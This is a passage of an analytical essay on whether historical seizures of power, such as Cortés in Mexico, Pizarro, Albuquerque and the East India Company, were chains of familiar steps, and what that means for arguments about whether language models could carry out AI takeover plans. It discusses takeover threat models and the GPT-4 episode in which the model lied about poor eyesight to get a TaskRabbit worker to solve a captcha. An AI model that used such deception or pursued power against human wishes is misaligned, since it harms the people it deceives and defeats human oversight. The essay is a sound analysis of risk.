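# Are seizures of power chains of familiar steps? Conquests, coups and corporate takeovers, and what they imply for AI catastrophe plans

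## The claim that AI catastrophe plans have no precedent, and the reply from history

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control of human affairs against human wishes. The term does not cover a person, company or government using AI to seize power. No AI takeover has happened, and researchers disagree about whether one could. Much of the disagreement is about whether language models, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, could complete a long, hostile plan.

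Some sceptics argue that a language model could not plan a takeover because the plan would be too new. The model learns from what people have written, which includes no account of a successful takeover by a machine. One reply is that people have seized power in ways that were new as a whole, but they seem to have used moves that others had made before, such as finding allies, deceiving rulers and capturing revenue. Hernán Cortés did this in Mexico, and the English East India Company did it in Bengal. Military coups and hostile corporate takeovers are less grand examples, but there are far more of them to count. If people have combined old moves into new kinds of conquest, a machine might be able to do so too.

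A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Its developers start with a very large network of adjustable numbers, run text through it, and alter the numbers a little at a time to improve the predictions. The text and any other material they use for this are the training data. A developer can then turn the finished model into an agent by connecting it to a web browser, a command line or an email account and letting it act repeatedly towards a goal.

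A world model is an internal representation that lets an agent predict what would follow from actions it has not taken. For example, someone moving a wardrobe up a narrow staircase can usually picture the turn on the landing, see that the wardrobe will jam there, and take the doors off before she starts. Working out the results of a plan before trying it is called counterfactual simulation. A person who could not do this might still move wardrobes well enough if he had moved many up similar stairs, but he would fail on an unfamiliar staircase.

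Researchers have long disputed, by the standards of the field, whether language models have world models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the doubt arises because language models learn only by predicting text, while other artificial agents act in an environment and get feedback on the consequences. That contrast has since blurred, because developers now also train language models by setting them tasks and scoring the results. The paper also notes that there is no standard test for a world model. Researchers define the term loosely, and it is hard to devise an experiment that can tell a world model from a collection of shallow rules of thumb. The best behavioural evidence comes from testing models on new problems that memorised shortcuts cannot solve.

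### The argument in premises

The sceptical argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A plan for an AI catastrophe is unlike anything in the training data.
2. The habits that a language model learns cover only situations that resemble its training data.
3. To carry out a plan that falls outside those habits, an agent needs counterfactual simulation.
4. Language models lack counterfactual simulation.
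5. Therefore a language model cannot carry out a plan for an AI catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. This version of the argument is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed below states it in exactly this form.

The nearest developed statement is "Why I Am Not an AI Doomer", an essay by the writer Sarah Constantin, published in April 2023. Her link post on the forum LessWrong lists what she thought current research might fail to give an AI system: an adequate world model, causal inference, and goals that survive a change in how the system describes the world. Causal inference matters because an agent has to work out which actions will achieve its goals, and a record of what tends to happen together does not settle what an action would cause. Umbrellas and rain often appear together, for example,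 but opening an umbrella does not cause rain. Constantin illustrated the point about goals with chess. An engine that has learned the game in one notation generally cannot use its knowledge in another, and a machine that changed how it describes the world might similarly lose its goals. She concluded that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals coherently and persistently. She thought agents with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any intellectual task a human can, were more than ten years away.

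Her three requirements support premises 3 and 4, but not premise 1, which concerns precedent. Engineers might also be able to meet them. A programmer can put a translator in front of the chess engine, and a video game lets a program easily intervene in a small world millions of times, which is the kind of practice that teaches cause and effect.

Constantin later wrote in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stands by the essay as written. Most of its argument had rested on doubt that machine learning was on course to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence, or even of animal intelligence, and she now expects the industry to create full minds sooner or later. She had assumed that nobody would pay to train robots with AI and that researchers with unorthodox ideas would get no funding, but the robot maker Figure AI raised $675 million, and she found that such researchers did get funded.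 She argues that when enough money is on offer to whoever builds the most powerful technology, competition selects for groups that can build it. This changes her forecast about future systems, but it doesn't show that the models of the day could simulate a plan.

She still had two doubts. First, she thought that mastering the physical world requires contact with it, so a model that learned only from digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology. She was also willing to bet that no drug would reach clinical trials without in vitro experiments before the animal tests. Second, she thought "agency" or "goal-seeking" was something special, though she did not claim to understand it fully. It might include awareness of one's own existence, and an AI system might need it before it could robustly protect itself or accumulate resources. She thought no model then available had it.

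The doubt about physical experiment is a strong objection to any plan that depends on a new weapon or technology. It is much weaker against a plan that consists of persuading people, paying them, and gaining control of accounts and offices, because a model can learn a great deal about those activities from text. The doubt about agency is harder to dismiss on general grounds, and what agents have done since then is better evidence on it than anything she had.

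### Later defenders

More recent sceptics tend to keep one part of the argument and drop or replace the rest. The University of Bath's press release *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) relies on something close to premise 2. It reports research, done with the Technical University of Darmstadt, according to which language models can follow instructions and use language well but cannot master new skills without explicit instruction. The researchers infer that the models remain controllable, predictable and safe, and so pose no threat to humanity's existence. That inference assumes that a catastrophe would require a new skill. If old skills are enough, a model could be as limited as the researchers describe and still be dangerous. A person could also supply the explicit instruction.

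The blog Deep Dish made a different case in 2025. Its author gives up premise 4, granting that language models have worked out causal rules and world models from text and use them to solve problems absent from their training data. The author's sceptical case rests instead on agency and creativity. Agency, on this view, belongs to systems that must keep themselves from falling apart, such as amoebas, and chatbots don't have to do this. Creativity is meant in the physicist David Deutsch's sense of producing new explanations. To show what it feels like, the post borrows a passage from Constantin about someone repairing a device who tries all the usual tricks without success, stops, looks again, and sees that one part goes behind another. In a follow-up, *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, the author reports changing their mind about one part of the argument and holding more firmly to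 another.

Creativity is the more useful of the two for this question. Constantin's repairer needs a flash of insight only because the usual tricks have failed, so we can check the historical record for how often people who seized power needed one.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a much stronger claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarizes their argument as saying that human-level intelligence comes from a complex dynamic system, that mathematics cannot model such systems in a way that would let a computer emulate them, and that computers will therefore never have AGI. *The Hat Cupboard*, a review of the book, infers that no AI could ever conceive a plan to enslave humanity. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied to the first edition, which has the same core argument as the second. He objects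 that they show only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. History cannot settle this dispute. Even if computers can never fully match human intelligence, that doesn't establish how much intelligence a seizure of power takes.

Premise 4 now looks too blunt. *What's the Plan?* (2024) examined whether models grasp what must be true before an action is possible and what is true after it, and found significant weaknesses. Developers have long since replaced the models it examined, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. *General agents need world models* (2025) is a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind on what an agent's behaviour reveals about the model of the world it must contain. If its title is right, a sceptic who grants that a system competently pursues a wide range of goals must also grant that it has a world model.

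A weaker form of premise 4 has better support. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, and a seizure of power takes place mostly in the social and mental worlds. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that language models can overestimate a plan's chance of success when they do not know what other actors will do. In a seizure of power, those actors include rivals, guards and doubtful allies. A model may therefore simulate other people's reactions badly, which is a reason to expect its plans to fail often, but not a reason to think it would never attempt one.

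### The reply from history

The historical reply disputes premise 1 but not premises 2, 3 or 4. Suppose a language model can do only what resembles its training data. That data includes histories, memoirs, court records and business reporting, which describe thousands of people gaining power. If a catastrophic plan breaks down into the kinds of moves described there, then the model's learned habits cover each move. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already used conquistadors as a guide to what an AI takeover might look like.

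Taken literally, premise 1 is false, because people have posted AI takeover plans on the public web, where developers collect training data. *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* tells a story in phases, beginning with an American company scaling up a language model. *Could simulating an AGI taking over the world actually lead* raises the worry that a model might act out such a story because someone asked it to. But a story doesn't prove that its steps work, so the sceptic can easily restate the premise as a claim about plans that somebody has actually carried out. From here on, premise 1 has that meaning.

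Testing the reply requires defining a few terms. A *step* is one recognisable move in a seizure of power, such as winning an ally, taking a ruler hostage or capturing a source of revenue. A *chain* is the ordered series of steps from the first move to control. In a chain that works, earlier steps make later ones possible. For example, captured revenue pays soldiers, who then take the next city. *Decomposition* means describing a seizure of power as a chain of steps and asking whether anyone had taken each step before. A *precedent* is an earlier case that the actor knew about or could have known about. A *repertoire*, a term from the sociologist Charles Tilly, is all the steps that people in a given time and place know how to perform.

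For example, a tenant might remove the chairman of her residents' association, which nobody in the building has done before. She reads the rules, persuades three neighbours to support her, collects signatures for a special meeting, gathers proxy votes from people who will be away, and wins the vote. Each of these steps happens in residents' associations every year.

### Three readings of "no precedent"

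The tenant's case also shows that "no precedent" can mean three things.

It can mean that at least one of the *steps* the plan depends on has no precedent. This is the boldest reading and the easiest to check, since one can go through a seizure of power step by step and look for earlier cases. If it holds for AI catastrophe plans, premise 2 applies directly, because the model has nothing to imitate at that step.

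The claim can also mean that the *chain* has no precedent, because people have taken every step before but never in this order and to this end. A sceptic who means this accepts that the steps have precedents and asks who or what would link them. A well-known test of GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, shows why that question matters. The model got past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, by claiming to have poor eyesight and getting help from a worker hired through the site TaskRabbit. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes light of the episode. People with impaired vision often complain about captchas online, so the excuse was readily available. Human researchers had also told the model to use TaskRabbit, given it an account and a false identity, and prompted it when it lost track of the task. On this account, the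 deception drew on familiar material and the researchers did much of the linking between steps. A sceptic who explains the episode this way concedes that the deception has precedents and is now objecting only to the chain.

The claim can also mean that the plan's *outcome* has no precedent. That is true of an AI takeover, but it was also true of the first European conquest of an American empire and of the first coup in every country that has had one. The first event of any kind lacks a precedent in this sense, so this reading gives little reason to doubt the plan unless the new outcome also requires a new step, which brings back the first reading.

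Two kinds of finding would count against the historical reply. The first is a decisive new step, one that nobody had taken before and without which the chain would have failed. A new but inessential detail in an otherwise ordinary coup would not qualify. If most successful seizures of power depended on such a step, the historical evidence would support the sceptics, however many routine steps were also involved.

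The other is a chain that only foresight could have put together. Many chains need very little foresight. The actors take a step because it benefits them immediately, see where it has led, and choose the next. An agent that is poor at simulating what will happen could get far this way, at least if it could survive its mistakes. The evidence of foresight is a step that is disadvantageous or pointless when taken and makes sense only as preparation for something much later. Suppose the tenant had volunteered two years earlier for the thankless job of keeping the membership list, purely because she would one day need to know who could vote. A habit of seizing the next opportunity would not explain that. We have to search the historical cases for steps like this, and for signs that the actor could not have corrected the plan along the way. Even if we found neither, it would still be an open question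 of logic whether an agent that can take each step can therefore take them all in order.

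## The conquistadors: which steps were already routine

Hernán Cortés left Cuba for Yucatán in February 1519 with eleven ships, 508 soldiers, 110 sailors and about 200 Indigenous and enslaved people. Two and a half years later he and a far larger army of Indigenous allies captured Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Mexica, usually called the Aztecs in English. No European had conquered an American empire before. The historian Terraciano considers the war the best documented series of events in the early Americas, which makes it a good test of whether a seizure of power can be broken down into familiar steps. But many of the documents come from men who were asking the crown for rewards and had reason to exaggerate.

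The historian Matthew Restall argues that Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, the conqueror of Peru, "were not original in their decisions and actions" (*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, 2003, quoted in SuperSummary's study guide). He traces their methods to at least a century of Spanish and Portuguese expansion. The usual procedure included finding a native ally and an interpreter, using displays of violence, and seizing a native ruler in public.

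In *Global Conquistadors*, Fabian (2024) follows several dozen men who fought in more than one of Spain's wars between 1480 and 1521, in places as far apart as Granada, the Canary Islands, Italy, North Africa and Mexico. He argues that the skills they learned in one war prepared them for the next. So the Spanish had a repertoire in Tilly's sense, and we know the names of some of the men who carried it across the Atlantic.

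### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés began with a legal problem. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had given him authority to trade along the coast but not to settle it, and a rebel could expect to hang. Cortés's solution was to found a town. He named a council for the new town of Veracruz, mostly from his own supporters, and resigned his command, on the ground that Velázquez had no jurisdiction there. His men then acclaimed him as their leader. The council recorded his appointment as chief justice and captain until the emperor decided otherwise, and agents sailed for Spain with treasure. Rubio Andrada and Rubio Muñoz, in *Aproximación histórica a los inicios del caudillismo*, argue that he was following the example of Vasco Núñez de Balboa. (They date the council to July 1519, which must be slightly late, since a petition to it survives from 20 June with 344 signatures.)

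Balboa had gone to the mainland around 1510 as a stowaway on the ship of a lawyer named Enciso. Enciso's party founded a town at Darién, near the present border of Panama and Colombia, but the land was in the territory of another governor, Diego de Nicuesa, so Enciso had no legal authority there. The settlers elected Balboa as one of two magistrates. He refused to let Nicuesa land, sent Enciso to Spain as a prisoner, and sent gold to the royal officials, including a rumoured private present for the treasurer. In December 1511 King Ferdinand confirmed him as interim governor.

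Cortés was a notary on Hispaniola at the time and had nearly joined the expedition. Rubio Andrada and Rubio Muñoz infer Balboa's influence on him from the resemblance between the two cases and from what Cortés was in a position to hear, which is enough for a precedent. Cortés improved on the device by choosing the councillors himself, whereas Balboa had to win an election. It was still useful after the conquest. In December 1521 the Veracruz council met at Cempoala to deal with Cristóbal de Tapia, who had come to take over as governor. *Lo que pasó con Cristóbal de Tapia*, in García Icazbalceta, records their refusal to admit him. A new governor had Balboa executed in January 1519, a month before Cortés sailed for Yucatán.

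Using interpreters was already an old practice when Cortés reached Mexico. SuperSummary recounts how some Caribbean islanders raised their arms and shouted at Christopher Columbus, who took this for a welcome until his interpreter told him they were planning to kill him. But two expeditions had explored the same coast as Cortés in 1517 and 1518 without good interpreters. On the island of Cozumel, Cortés picked up Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya. In Tabasco he acquired an enslaved woman, Malintzin or Doña Marina, who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. Aguilar and Malintzin translated in relay, and through them Cortés learned how the Mexica empire worked. Practice could not have guaranteed that he would find them within a few weeks of each other.

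Interpreters allowed Cortés to seek allies, first among the Totonacs on the coast and then in Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with the Mexica for decades. Spaniards had already received such help on Hispaniola, where the ruler Guacanagarí helped them put down a revolt in 1495, according to WorldHistory.us. Fabian writes that native allies also took part in the conquests of Gran Canaria and Tenerife. The Castilians had also benefited from a civil war in Granada, where the emir's son Boabdil rebelled against his father in 1482.

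Displays of violence were routine too. In October 1519, at Cholula, the Spaniards and their Tlaxcalan allies killed thousands of people, many of them unarmed and gathered in a courtyard. Sixteen years earlier, Nicolás de Ovando, the governor of Hispaniola, had heard rumours of a revolt and arranged a meeting with Anacaona, a ruler who had welcomed the Spaniards. His men burned many of her nobles alive in a house and later hanged her. ICT retells this story from an 1855 history. In Cuba, where Cortés had served under Velázquez, the Spaniards had burned the chief Hatuey at the stake.

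The most famous step is the seizure of Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, in his own capital, but taking a ruler captive was not new. Two Andalusian lords had captured Boabdil in battle in 1483, and the Castilians released him as a vassal, which kept the civil war going. On Hispaniola, the Spaniards took the chief Caonabo in 1494 by pretending friendship. The story goes that Alonso de Ojeda gave him handcuffs, which he mistook for bracelets. Washington Irving's *The life and voyages of Christopher Colombus. Volume 2* describes how Spaniards found another chief, Cotubanamá, and prepared to burn him on the spot, but then decided to send him to Ovando in chains.

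The Spaniards had removed both Hispaniola chiefs from their people. Cortés instead kept Moctezuma in place and tried to govern through him, and I know of no close earlier case in the Caribbean.

It is also unclear how far Cortés succeeded. Spanish accounts present Moctezuma as submissive from the first meeting, but according to SuperSummary, the Nahuatl version suggests that he was showing the elaborate courtesy of a powerful host, which the Spaniards misread.

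In the spring of 1520 Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés marched to the coast, surprised Narváez at night, took him prisoner and recruited most of his men. Balboa had also taken over the followers of his Spanish rivals, but by manoeuvre, without a battle. Of all Cortés's steps, defeating and absorbing a rival Spanish force has the weakest precedent in the Indies. It was also a response to an emergency, and Cortés could not have planned it in advance.

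While Cortés was away, fighting broke out in Tenochtitlan. He returned, Moctezuma died, and in the summer of 1520 the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of the city with heavy losses. To besiege the city the following year, Cortés needed control of the lake, so he had thirteen small warships built. Fabian links the fleet to the experience of veterans of the Italian Wars. Shipwrights prepared the timbers in Tlaxcala, and allied porters carried them over the mountains to the lake.

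The ships are good evidence of foresight, because the builders had to start work in the hills months before the siege, and the ships were useless until someone moved them to the water. But Cortés had already seen what happened to an army without boats on that lake, so he was correcting a failure he had survived. The besiegers also tried a catapult, an ancient weapon described in many books, but its stone went straight up and came down on the machine.

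The last step was the betrayal of the allies. Kokotajlo says that the Spaniards later imposed their rule on the whole region, violating the treaties they had signed. Alonso de Lugo had already betrayed allies on Tenerife in the 1490s, when he enslaved people from the groups that had sided with him. In Mexico the process was slower than "betrayal" suggests. Restall's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* gives the usual summary, in which victory on 13 August 1521 completed the conquest and began three centuries of colonial rule, and adds that scholars now have a more complex picture. Most Indigenous people under Spanish rule went on living in their own communities under their own elders, for centuries in some places.

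So nearly every step had a precedent that Cortés knew or could have known about. The partial exceptions are governing through a ruler held captive in his own capital and absorbing an army sent to arrest Cortés. Neither seems to be the kind of decisive new step that would support premise 1. Cortés lost control of the capital despite holding its ruler, and European armies had long made surprise attacks and recruited defeated soldiers.

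### What Pizarro copied and what Albuquerque did differently

Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By then the whole chain of steps had a precedent. Rubio Andrada and Rubio Muñoz think Moctezuma's captivity and death clearly influenced how Pizarro treated the Inca ruler Atahualpa. Pizarro promised peace, ambushed Atahualpa's retinue at their first meeting, held him for months, gave orders through him and then killed him. He allied himself with Inca factions, took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca.

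Pizarro drew on his own experience as well as stories about Cortés. He had sailed with Ojeda's expedition, the same venture that took Balboa to Darién, and had spent more than twenty years in the Indies. It is hard to say how much either imitation or experience would have achieved alone.

Afonso de Albuquerque, who fought for Portugal in the Indian Ocean, wanted strategic ports from which the Portuguese could control trade, and did not try to conquer whole empires. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, but his enemies sometimes had more cannon. Like Cortés and Pizarro, he exploited local conflicts to find allies, but he was not helped by a plague or a civil war.

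His campaign also involved more planning. Kokotajlo reports that Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king draw up the plan in 1506, before he carried it out. That matters for premise 3, the claim that an unfamiliar plan requires counterfactual simulation. Cortés could mostly choose his next step from where he was, but anyone choosing ports to control an ocean's trade must have some idea of what will follow from holding them. Still, the Portuguese had been sailing around Africa, taking ports and building forts for most of a century, so the plan extended a familiar practice to a new ocean.

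### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo used these three men to argue that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly. He thinks it can do this with a tiny share of the world's resources, only a modest advantage in technology and cunning, very little information at the start, and serious quarrels in its own ranks. He wrote the essay in 2020 and acknowledged that he was not a historian. He later added that he had read three large history books on the subject and stood by his original claims.

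He thinks technology mattered but doubts that it was enough. For example, he doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He suggests that the Spaniards also relied on strategic and diplomatic skill. He thinks they had more of it because they had done this sort of thing before, since it would be too great a coincidence for one small region to have produced so many born geniuses at once.

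This fits Restall's account rather well, since a routine procedure is a form of experience. But Kokotajlo seems to exaggerate one of the four handicaps when he says Cortés invaded knowing very little about Mexico. Cortés had reports from the voyages of 1517 and 1518, including news of a great inland empire, and he employed the pilot who had guided both voyages.

In discussion afterwards, he explained that he meant the essay, which was not about training data, to argue against the view that no one could take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. One version of this view, which he calls the China argument, is that China is far more capable than any individual and cannot take over the world, so an AI system would have to be vastly more capable than any individual to do so. The conquistadors are a counterexample to the general view because they started with far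 less power than their opponents and gained the rest by turning some of those opponents against others. For the same reason, he thinks an AI takeover might need no new physical technology, and might look like a conflict in which one human faction has AI advisers who end up in charge.

Using the conquistadors to answer the training-data argument is a further step, and one of Kokotajlo's own remarks makes it harder. He concedes that presumably no AI would have experience of taking over the world, though he suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefits. If experience was half of the conquistadors' advantage, this answer depends on the claim that reading about other people's experience can replace having it. Fabian's veterans knew about sieges from having been in them. A language model has access to far more accounts of conquest than Pizarro ever heard, but it has not had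 to find out what an account leaves out, as the catapult's builders did.

### Smallpox

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made the main early objection, arguing that European diseases explained the conquests and that technology and strategy had little to do with them. Smallpox, measles and other infections killed perhaps 90 to 95 per cent of the population of the Americas in the long run. Many African states had no better technology than the Incas, yet Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Barnett attributed this to African immunity to the same diseases. If he is right, Cortés's steps are nearly irrelevant, and the sensible lesson for AI would be to worry about engineered pandemics.

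Kokotajlo responded by adding a caveat to the essay, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", which he withdrew after further reading. He pointed out that disease did not help Albuquerque. He also thought disease worked mainly by causing disorder, and that ordinary wars and rebellions cause plenty of that too. On Africa, he replied that if disease kept Europeans out, then Africa was not a case where technology and experience had been tried and failed.

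Much of the argument turned on how far a state is weakened when 90 per cent of its population dies. He assumed that its strength falls roughly in proportion, so that a size disadvantage of 10,000 to one becomes 1,000 to one, and overcoming that is still remarkable. Barnett thought this was far too mechanical. He argued that when nine people in ten have died, the chain of command is gone, the survivors can't organise a defence, and the society has more or less ceased to function. Another participant suggested that on Barnett's view the loss of power was more like 99.9 per cent. That would reduce the disadvantage to ten to one and make the conquest much less surprising.

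Neither side had a way to measure power. The 90 per cent figure is also probably wrong for both conquests, because it describes the cumulative effect of many epidemics over more than a century. Kokotajlo recalled that the loss at the time of the conquests was closer to half, comparable to the Black Death in Europe. He predicted that historians would find few cases of small bands of outsiders taking over European states after the Black Death, but admitted that he had not looked into it.

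One commenter, citing Charles Mann's *1493*, said that disease had weakened the native societies before Cortés arrived. Kokotajlo then read the book and found that an early sentence does say this, but the later account has smallpox arriving after Moctezuma was dead and Cortés had fled the capital. Other accounts say that it came with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés. Either way, Cortés had his legal cover, interpreters and Tlaxcalan allies, and had held Moctezuma for months, before smallpox could have helped him. It may well have helped him in the siege, because it killed Moctezuma's successor and a great many defenders, though it also killed Cortés's allies.

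In Peru, by contrast, the epidemic came before the conquest. The disease, usually identified as smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s. Two of his other sons then fought a civil war, which was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Pizarro's whole chain of steps depended on a situation that disease had helped to create.

One weakness of decomposing the conquests into steps is that a chain lists only what Cortés and Pizarro did, which leaves out smallpox. Someone could copy every step and still fail because no epidemic came. This does not help premise 1, since the steps are just as familiar, but it makes the conquistadors' successes a poor guide to how often such a chain would work.

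### Steel, horses and allies

Another commenter on the essay objected that the gap in technology was much larger than Kokotajlo allowed, and quoted a passage by the military historian Bret Devereaux on why Europe pulled ahead of the rest of the world after 1500. Drawing on work by John Guilmartin and Wayne Lee, Devereaux describes Native American armies as thousands of years behind those of the Old World in military technology, though not in many other technologies. He lists steel, horses, ocean-going ships, disciplined formations and germs, and thinks almost any one of them would probably have given an Old World agrarian society an overwhelming advantage. Apart from the ships, these things were old. A Roman legion or a Han Chinese army that could cross the ocean would have had many of the same advantages fifteen centuries earlier.

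Restall is less confident in any single cause. In a passage that SuperSummary quotes, he names disease, native disunity and Spanish steel, and says the expeditions would very probably have failed had any one been missing. This conflicts with the claim that one cause was enough by itself. The Spaniards had steel, horses and cannon when they were driven out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, which counts against that claim, at least for a single expedition. Devereaux could reply that another fleet would have come, and over a century he would probably be right, but a takeover plan does not usually get that long to try again.

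Kokotajlo told the commenter that he too regarded technology as the main factor, and asked whether Cortés's equipment would have been as effective if local people had used it. The question is fair, but nobody can test it. If the historians are right, the conquests are weaker evidence for the power of familiar steps than they seem. The steps would have worked because the conquistadors had an enormous advantage in force, and an AI system that knew every step would still need an equivalent advantage.

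A different problem is that Cortés's allies carried out much of the chain. At the final siege, by Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* reports his conclusion that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives. Tlaxcala's leaders had their own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlan and saw the Spaniards as a means of doing it. Their warriors did most of the fighting and their porters moved the ships. However, Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) criticizes Restall for sometimes attacking straw men, because earlier historians had already refuted much of what he calls myth.

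The allies are consistent with the view that a takeover needs more power than everyone else combined, because an actor too weak to meet that requirement alone can win other people's power. But they do change the answer to who joined the steps together. Cortés did not have to foresee and manage everything, because thousands of people who knew the country were pursuing plans of their own that happened to suit him. An agent with a poor model of the world could benefit from the same kind of help if it could find people whose aims overlapped with its own.

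### How often the same steps failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had picked three lucky winners. He replied that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to try to control. His reply holds for the largest targets, but it leaves out many other expeditions.

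Narváez led one of them. He had helped conquer Cuba and had learned firsthand how Cortés operated. In 1528 he landed in Florida with about 400 people and marched inland with about 300. He lost contact with his ships, found no rich empire, and drowned when his men tried to escape along the coast in improvised boats. Only four of those who went inland reached Mexico, eight years after the landing.

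Hernando de Soto is an even better test, because he had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa. He landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and over 200 horses. He repeated the procedure many times, taking local chiefs hostage and demanding food and porters. In 1540 he seized the chief Tascalusa, whose people ambushed the Spaniards at the town of Mabila. The Spaniards won but lost many men, horses and supplies. De Soto died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his army eventually escaped to Mexico. A chief in that region controlled only his own territory, so taking one hostage gained the Spaniards a few weeks of food and made them new enemies further along their route.

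The Maya were hard to conquer for a similar reason. They lived in many separate states, and no single ruler could surrender for the others. Francisco de Montejo, one of the agents Cortés had sent to Spain from Veracruz, began his invasion of Yucatán in 1527. He had to give up twice before his son established lasting Spanish towns in the 1540s. The last independent Maya kingdom, that of the Itza, held out until 1697. Restall says the wars in greater Mexico and Mesoamerica went on into the twentieth century.

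Albuquerque also failed at least twice. In January 1510 he and the royal marshal Fernando Coutinho attacked Calicut. The defenders killed Coutinho and wounded Albuquerque, and the Portuguese fled to their ships. In 1513 he attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, but his scaling ladders broke under the weight of his men, and he never took the city. Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but one of the plan's main purposes was to close the Red Sea route, and the Portuguese could not do that without Aden.

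There were earlier disasters and smaller ones. Rubio Andrada and Rubio Muñoz call the expeditions of Ojeda and Nicuesa to the mainland calamitous, and say that the 1517 voyage to Yucatán ruined many participants. Fabian describes how Pedro de Alvarado, Cortés's former lieutenant, set out to plunder Quito in 1534 with 500 Spaniards and 4,000 Guatemalans. He chose one of the highest passes in the region, and nearly 100 of the Spaniards froze to death. Spanish control could also remain incomplete for generations in places considered conquered. *Contested Conquests* describes a royal order that called an expedition against escaped Africans on Hispaniola a "conquest", long after the island had supposedly been subdued.

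These cases refute the claim that failures were few, but they do not give a failure rate, because nobody has counted all the attempted conquests. The bias from studying successes is easier to measure with coups. Narváez, de Soto and Montejo had the right technology, the right experience and a procedure that had worked before. They lacked a target like Tenochtitlan or Cuzco, with a central government that an attacker could take over and resentful subjects who would help. Success therefore required recognising where the steps would work as well as being able to perform them. De Soto, despite his experience in Peru, spent three years trying them where they did not work.

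### What was new, and for whom

The Spaniards' methods in Mexico were new mostly in their scale and combination. They had used allies, hostages and legal devices against island chiefdoms, but not against an empire of several million people. The inland fleet combined shipbuilding, which they knew, with transport that only their allies could provide. Nobody in 1519 knew that these methods would work on such a large state, and for a few weeks in 1520 they seemed to be failing.

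These steps were much less familiar to the people they attacked. The Mexica had built an empire with alliances, tribute, hostages and exemplary violence, but they had never seen horses or steel swords, and they had no reports from Hispaniola of what Spaniards did after being received as guests. Each time the Spaniards seized a ruler, they had several precedents to draw on, while the ruler had none. Atahualpa might have been more careful at his meeting with Pizarro if he had heard what happened to Moctezuma, but there is no sign that the news had reached him. Kokotajlo similarly says that the conquistadors had experience of this sort of thing and the locals did not.

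He later compared this with Japan in the 1850s, where the Dutch had warned the government that an American fleet was coming and the country's actual ruler stayed well away from the visitors. He did not think this was the main reason Japan kept its independence, but the case suggests that a record of earlier seizures also helps the defender. A hostile AI system would be in a worse position than Pizarro in this respect, since the people it tried to deceive could have read the same histories.

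The Incas did learn from experience. Manco Inca had watched the Spaniards govern through him, and in 1536 he escaped and raised a huge army against them. His forces wiped out four relief columns by trapping them in mountain gorges, where horses were of little use. He could not retake Cuzco, and his followers drifted away, but his successors kept an independent Inca state in the mountains until 1572.

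## The East India Company: a conquest without a master plan

Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire within a few years of landing. But the English East India Company traded in India for about 150 years before it took control of a large province, so it is a good case for asking whether a seizure of power needs anyone who can foresee the whole chain of steps.

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. It was owned by shareholders, but it gradually acquired powers that we now associate with governments. According to Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), it could make laws and wage war using the Crown's ships from 1600, raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers from 1661, and mint money from 1677.

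For much of the eighteenth century, the East India Company's head office had as few as 35 staff, in a London building five windows wide, according to William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books about it (New York Times essay, August 2026, reprinted by DT Next). But by 1803 the Company had an army of about 200,000 men in India, roughly twice the size of the British Army. ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) says 260,000. Most of these soldiers were Indians, and Indian taxes paid for them.

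### The failed war of 1686–90

The Company first tried to get its way in India by force in 1686, and it lost badly. The Mughal empire then ruled most of the subcontinent, and its emperor, Aurangzeb, had one of the largest armies in the world. Sir Josiah Child, who ran the Company in London, was disputing customs duties and other payments with Mughal officials in Bengal. He sent a fleet with several hundred soldiers and orders to seize and fortify the port of Chittagong.

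They never took it. Mughal troops pushed the Company out of its trading post at Hugli, and fever killed many of the men who retreated to a swampy island downriver. On the west coast, Company ships seized Mughal vessels, and in 1689 a Mughal admiral landed at Bombay and besieged the fort for over a year. In 1690 the Company's envoys prostrated themselves before Aurangzeb. The Company paid a fine of 150,000 rupees and regained permission to trade.

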